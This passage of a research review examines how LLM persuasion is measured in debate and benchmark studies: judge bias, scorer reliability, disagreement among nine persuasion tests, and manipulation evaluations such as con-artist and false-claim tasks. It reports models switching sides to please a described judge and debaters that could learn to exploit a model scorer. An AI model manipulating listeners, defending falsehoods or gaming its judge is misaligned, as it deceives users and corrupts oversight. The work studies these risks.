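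The researchers used four models as debaters: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas and some contested opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. To find each model's view, they asked every question five times and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers. In each debate, each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words.

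To measure persuasiveness, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge debates between every pair of models and calculated Elo ratings from its verdicts. In the debates with simultaneous speeches, o3 had the highest rating, 111, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 13, GPT-4o at −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88. All four models had higher ratings in debates where they defended their own view than in debates where they opposed it.

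GPT-5 judged quality by comparing two arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it, without knowing which was which. It chose which argument was more relevant, which was clearer, which had better evidence and which attacked the opponent less. It preferred the arguments against the model's own view for relevance, clarity and evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). Models also attacked their opponents slightly more when they argued against their own view.

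Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't believe takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments. They base this on research about people, and say it is unclear whether it applies to language models.

The measures of persuasiveness and quality came from different models, so their disagreement may come from differences between Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5 rather than from a difference between persuasiveness and quality. Having each model produce both measures would separate these explanations.

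The judge's own opinions may also explain why models won when they defended their beliefs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the same question repeatedly with different debaters, it chose the same side 84% to 86% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that its prior beliefs mattered a great deal. Many of the dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, have an answer that most chatbots would give. If the debaters and the judge all agree on the answer, the debater defending its own view will usually win, however well it argues. Swapping sides makes the comparison between models fair but doesn't solve this problem, because both models still believe the popular answer. A better test would use only questions on which the two debaters disagree.

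#### The advantage of speaking second

Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which the models took turns, so the second speaker could answer every speech and had the last word. They swapped the speaking order so that a stronger model wouldn't benefit from always going second. The judge still favoured the second speaker by a wide margin in five of the six pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

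Turn-taking also changed the order of the weaker models. GPT-4o ranked above Gemini 2.0 Flash when they spoke simultaneously, but slightly below it when they took turns (−60 versus −54). So a rating from one format may not apply to the other.

#### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with the model's own view and let the model pick a side. Models often switched to the side the described judge would favour, but rarely switched without a description. A debater that knows its judge can thus gain an advantage before making any argument. The real judge did not have the described personality, so this part of the study does not show whether switching would have helped the models win.

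### Can a persuadable model grade persuasion?

If confident language or extra length can sway a language model that judges debates, the same features can sway one that scores argument quality. Debate training could then raise both the win rate and the quality score just by making speeches more impressive, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had improved the reasoning.

The Touché results support this objection. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) later examined how far the six scoring models agreed. In one exchange, a user said that the Earth is a spheroid, and the debating system, which was supposed to argue against this, gave further evidence for it. The human annotators failed the reply on all four maxims because it argued for the user's side, but all six models passed it on all four. The reply was clear and accurate, and a single question about which side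 it supported would have exposed the problem.

Scoring with several models doesn't necessarily help. Correlations between the six models' scores ranged from about 0.65 to 0.91 on quantity, quality and relation. The average correlation across the maxims was 0.84 between two Claude models and 0.77 between two GPT models, so some of the agreement probably reflects shared training. Miyaguchi and Johnston tried to identify the most accurate scorers from how much the scorers agreed with one another. With only the six models as scorers, this method ranked the debating systems exactly as a plain average did.

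They then added scores from a small Llama model, which correlated much less with the others, and allowed for shared errors within model families. Even so, a scorer's estimated accuracy on quality correlated only weakly with its official result (rank correlation 0.29). Agreement among scorers is therefore not much evidence that they are right, though the comparison involved few scorers and depends on the official labels.

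The belief study partly answers the objection. In it, the side that lost more debates received higher quality ratings, so a model scorer doesn't always agree with a model judge. But this shows only that the two measurements differ. The quality scorer could have been responding to elaborate language that didn't sway the judge.

A more promising approach is to reduce the influence of rhetoric on the scorer. Miyaguchi and Johnston recommend replacing the single quality score with separate checks of factual accuracy, support from evidence, validity of reasoning and usefulness in the debate. The coherence tests go further by removing the rhetoric before anyone judges the logic. There is still little evidence that narrower questions help. When Ocampo and colleagues told Llama 70B to consider the taxonomy's narrower criteria, its correlation with the human ranking was only slightly higher than under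 the plain prompt. The model still gave only one overall answer, so they did not test separate scores.

Researchers can also test the scorer itself by making two altered copies of each of 100 arguments. One copy would contain a planted contradiction in the same style, and the other would keep the reasoning but use more confident language. A good scorer of cogency should pick the original over the contradictory copy nearly every time, and over the confident copy about half the time. If it picks the original over the contradictory copy in only 60 cases, but picks the confident copy over the original in 75, its scores depend more on style than on logic. Liu and colleagues' rewritten detective debates already contain planted fallacies and jargon, so they could supply some of the material.

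Even a scorer that passes this test should not be used in training, because a debater could learn to exploit errors that the planted flaws did not cover. People should also check a sample of its scores on the trained debater's speeches.

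## Whether different persuasion tests agree

Debate win rates are one way to measure persuasion. Other published tests have a model try to raise support for a political claim, defend a false statement or persuade someone to hand over money. Papers often present the result of a single test as the model's persuasiveness. If these tests measured the same skill, they should rank models in roughly the same order, but a comparison from October 2026 found very little agreement between the rankings.

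### Reliability and convergent validity

A test is reliable if it gives consistent scores. Researchers can check this by running the same items twice, or by splitting the items into two halves and correlating the models' scores on the two halves. Scores from half the items are noisier than scores from the full test, so researchers convert a correlation of r between the halves into a reliability of 2r / (1 + r) for the full test. If the halves correlate at 0.70, the full test's reliability is 0.82.

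A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Counting the words in each speech, for example, would be almost perfectly reliable but would measure length. Researchers normally check a new test against a trusted one, known as a gold standard, but persuasion has none. They can instead check whether several tests meant to measure persuasion agree, which is called convergent validity. Agreement doesn't prove that the tests measure persuasion, since they may share a bias, but if reliable tests disagree, they can't all be measuring the same thing.

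In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models differently. Whether a language model graded the answers was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than the concept they were meant to measure. Two persuasion tests could therefore agree mainly because both use a model as the judge. Desai and colleagues also caution that a weak correlation may mean the concept has several sides, so two tests can disagree without either being faulty.

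### Nine tests on fifteen models

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1-mini played the listener in the seven tests that need a simulated one. GPT-4o was the judge in the three tests that need one. In three of the original studies, each model had served as its own listener, so its score reflected both how persuasive it was and how easily it was persuaded.

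The table gives each test's reliability and the correlation between its ranking of the models and their general capability. Dementaviciute and colleagues classify the last four tasks as manipulative and the others as rational persuasion.

| Test | What the model has to do | Reliability | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Raise a listener's support for a social or political claim | 0.98 | 0.90 |
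| Rationale | Justify a choice between two arguments better than GPT-4 did | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text by a person more persuasive | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get a listener to say a secret word without noticing | 0.97 | 0.58 |
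| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and get a listener to donate money | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince a listener of a false answer to a factual question | 0.98 | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Win two other debaters over to a wrong answer | 0.74 | Not calculated |

The only unreliable test was Mislead Debate, in which two copies of the listener answer a multiple-choice question, then discuss it for two rounds with the tested model, which defends an assigned wrong answer. When the researchers reran some of the items, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.43.

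They attribute much of this to their limit of 512 tokens per message, which was tighter than the original study's and cut some messages short, especially from models that reason before answering. When they regenerated the answers without the limit, reliability rose to 0.93, but the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the old one. The limit had therefore both added noise and changed what the test measured. Debate experiments also limit the length of speeches, so it matters whether a limit includes the model's private reasoning.

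#### How little the rankings agreed

The other eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, but the average rank correlation between them was only 0.25. At that correlation, two tests would put a random pair of models in the same order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. No two tests correlated above 0.73. Seven different models ranked first on at least one of the nine tests.

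Noise in the tests can't explain this. If two tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ and their scores correlate at ρ, the correlation without measurement noise would be about

ρ / √(r₁ × r₂)

For the two least reliable of the eight tests, the divisor is √(0.82 × 0.90), or 0.86, so the correction is small. The correction raises the average from 0.25 to 0.29, far below the 0.7 that Dementaviciute and colleagues use as a benchmark for tests of a single concept. The average depends on which models they chose. The interval that accounts for this choice runs from 0.00 to 0.50, and even 0.50 would be only moderate agreement.

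Most of the agreement came from weaker models, which most tests ranked near the bottom. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran on their own hardware, and 0.00 among the five they ran through providers' APIs, all released in 2026.

The zero is uncertain because five models are very few for a ranking. The reliabilities also come from all fifteen models, and a test that separates a weak model from a strong one may not separate two strong ones as well. If a test has a reliability of 0.90 across all the models, but the variance of true scores among the top five is only a quarter as large, its reliability among those five falls to 0.69. That would weaken the measured agreement between tests but not eliminate it, so the tests probably do agree less about the newest models, which matter most for safety.

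### Ability and willingness

The tests disagree partly because some models refuse some of the tasks. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, which measures how persuasive a model is in practice but not how persuasive it could be. Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on MakeMeSay because it refused every game. It ranked in the top two on four of the five rational persuasion tests but in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests.

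Leaving refusals out raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. This excludes only direct refusals, but a model can also decline by doing a different task. In False Claim, each model was asked to write 1,320 short texts supporting false answers. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused, but it corrected the false answer in 64% of its texts. When it did support the falsehood, it persuaded the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. If its corrections never misled the listener, its overall success rate would be about 33%.

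The 91% may overstate the model's ability, because it might support a false answer more often when that answer is easier to defend. A fairer comparison would use only the questions and strategies on which every model argued as instructed.

Counting only the supporting texts raised False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38. By a rough calculation, this alone would raise the average correlation across all eight tests from 0.25 to about 0.41, a larger increase than leaving out every direct refusal produced. Willingness therefore probably explains more of the disagreement than the 0.34 suggests. The other manipulation tests may also contain indirect refusals that nobody has counted.

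#### Manipulation in different settings

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found even less agreement between manipulation tasks. They tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings. In five of the settings (a bargaining game, a debate, a resource-sharing game, a sales conversation and a committee), they compared how often each model manipulated when its instructions allowed it. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales conversation, and the rankings for those two settings correlated at −0.54.

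With six models, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so the −0.54 could easily be chance. The two scores also measure different things. The sales score is the share of the seller's answers that were false or misleading, whether or not the buyer believed them. The debate score counts the debates in which the jurors' average belief moved at least 10 points towards the falsehood. A model that lies often but unconvincingly would score high on sales and low on debate. Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, but part of the disagreement may come from measuring attempts in one setting and successes in the other.

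Their debate setting also shows how much a result can depend on the audience. Claude Opus 4.7 always defended the truth, the tested model defended a falsehood, and three smaller models were the jurors. The jurors' initial lean towards the falsehood affected the result about four times as much as the incentive in the debater's instructions. Whether those instructions demanded honesty or allowed manipulation mattered even less.

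Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, that how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics on human listeners did not consistently predict whether it changed their beliefs or behaviour. Counting such tactics in a debater's transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect. In the experiments, the model discussed public policy, finance or health with people in Britain, the United States and India. There were 10,101 participants, including a control group that read information cards instead. Some versions of the model were told to use particular manipulative tactics, while others were given a hidden goal but told not to deceive.

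### General capability

Two persuasion tests can agree because both partly measure capability. More capable models may do better on a persuasion test because they follow instructions better, know more or write more clearly. For example, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) reports that coherent writing and staying on topic largely accounted for the advantage of larger models.

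Dementaviciute and colleagues measured capability as the average of standardised scores on two benchmarks, one for knowledge and reasoning and one for following instructions. They then calculated how far each pair of tests still agreed with capability held constant. If the tests correlate with each other at ρ₁₂ and with capability at ρ₁c and ρ₂c, the remaining correlation is

(ρ₁₂ − ρ₁c × ρ₂c) / √((1 − ρ₁c²)(1 − ρ₂c²))

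Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate with each other at 0.56, and with capability at 0.90 and 0.63. The product of the last two figures, 0.57, is the correlation we would expect if capability were the only link between the tests, so capability accounts for all of their agreement. Controlling for capability raises the correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat from −0.11 to 0.39. More capable models declined the false-claim task more often, which had hidden a similarity between the two tests.

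Controlling for capability lowered the average correlation across the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.15, a larger drop than random orderings of the models would usually produce (p = 0.01). The corrected figure may understate how much the tests agree about persuasion, because if knowing more makes a model more persuasive, the correction removes a real part of its persuasive ability. The corrected figure is still useful for checking whether a test adds anything to an ordinary capability benchmark. Subjective Opinion adds little, because its ranking of the models was closer to the capability ranking than to that of any other persuasion test.

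Capability and willingness together may also explain why the type of task seemed to matter. The five rational persuasion tests correlated with one another at 0.56 on average, while the three reliable manipulation tests correlated at 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rest. Removing either capability or refusals shrank the difference between the groups by about two thirds. The original difference is only suggestive, because the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight tests and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number tried.

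### Simulated listeners and adapted tests

All of these rankings come from automated tests, most of which use the same simulated listener. Changing the listener to Claude Haiku 4.5 in two tests gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on which model is the listener, but two models can share biases that people don't have.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found signs of such shared preferences. They gave eight models posts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, each with a reply, and asked whether the reply would change the poster's mind. Half of the replies had done so. The models were right only 54% to 59% of the time (a kappa of 0.08 to 0.18). Predicting one stranger's reaction is difficult, so low accuracy alone is weak evidence of a difference between models and people. But the models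 agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters. Replies that brought in new material persuaded people more often, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

Dementaviciute and colleagues also adapted each test rather than rerunning it in its full original form, so their results apply to the adapted versions. Using the same listener and judge throughout should, if anything, have made the tests agree more. Other changes could have reduced agreement, as the message limit in Mislead Debate did. The comparison also excluded tournaments between the evaluated models, so it does not directly test the Elo ratings common in debate research.

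### What a higher win rate could mean

A debater's win rate may rise during training because it has become better at persuading, more willing to argue its side or more capable in general, or because it has learned what one particular judge likes. The table lists a comparison for each explanation, assuming that the experimenters assign the debaters' answers and swap their sides.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that supports it |
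|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Recalculate the win rate on only the questions where both versions argued their assigned side | The gain shrinks |
| General capability | Train a second copy on the same questions, with reward for correct answers and no judge, then have it debate | The second copy gains as much |
| Fit to the judge | Show the same debates to judges from other model families, and to people | The gain is smaller with the new judges |
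| Ability to persuade | Compare the trained debater with the second copy before new judges, leaving out concessions | A gain remains |

The first comparison matters most for debaters defending false answers, because untrained models often concede. Suppose a model defends a false answer in 100 debates. It concedes 30 and wins 28 of the other 70, or 40%. After training, it never concedes and wins 40 out of 100. Its overall win rate has risen from 28% to 40%, although it is no better at arguing.

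General capability is harder to separate. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run won't separate it, because capability and win rate may rise together for different reasons. The second copy in the table is a better control, but imperfect. Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to follow, so the debate-trained model could look more persuasive by comparison. It would also help to compare versions of the two models that solve equally many problems on their own.

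Studies outside debate have tested the same persuader on different listeners. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models to persuade Llama 3.1 8B, and the trained models also became more persuasive to Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, the trained model persuaded Qwen3 14B, the listener used in training, 52% of the time. It persuaded two listeners not used in training, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, 75% and 45% of the time. Some listeners agree more readily than others, so measuring how much of the improvement carried over requires comparing these rates with the untrained model's success rate for each listener.

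Tests that disagree about which of fifteen models is most persuasive might still agree that training made one model more persuasive. No published study appears to have checked this by running several persuasion tests on a model before and after debate training. False Claim would be a particularly useful test to include, with corrections counted separately, because a model that has practised defending assigned false answers might score higher either because it argues for falsehoods better or because it no longer corrects them.
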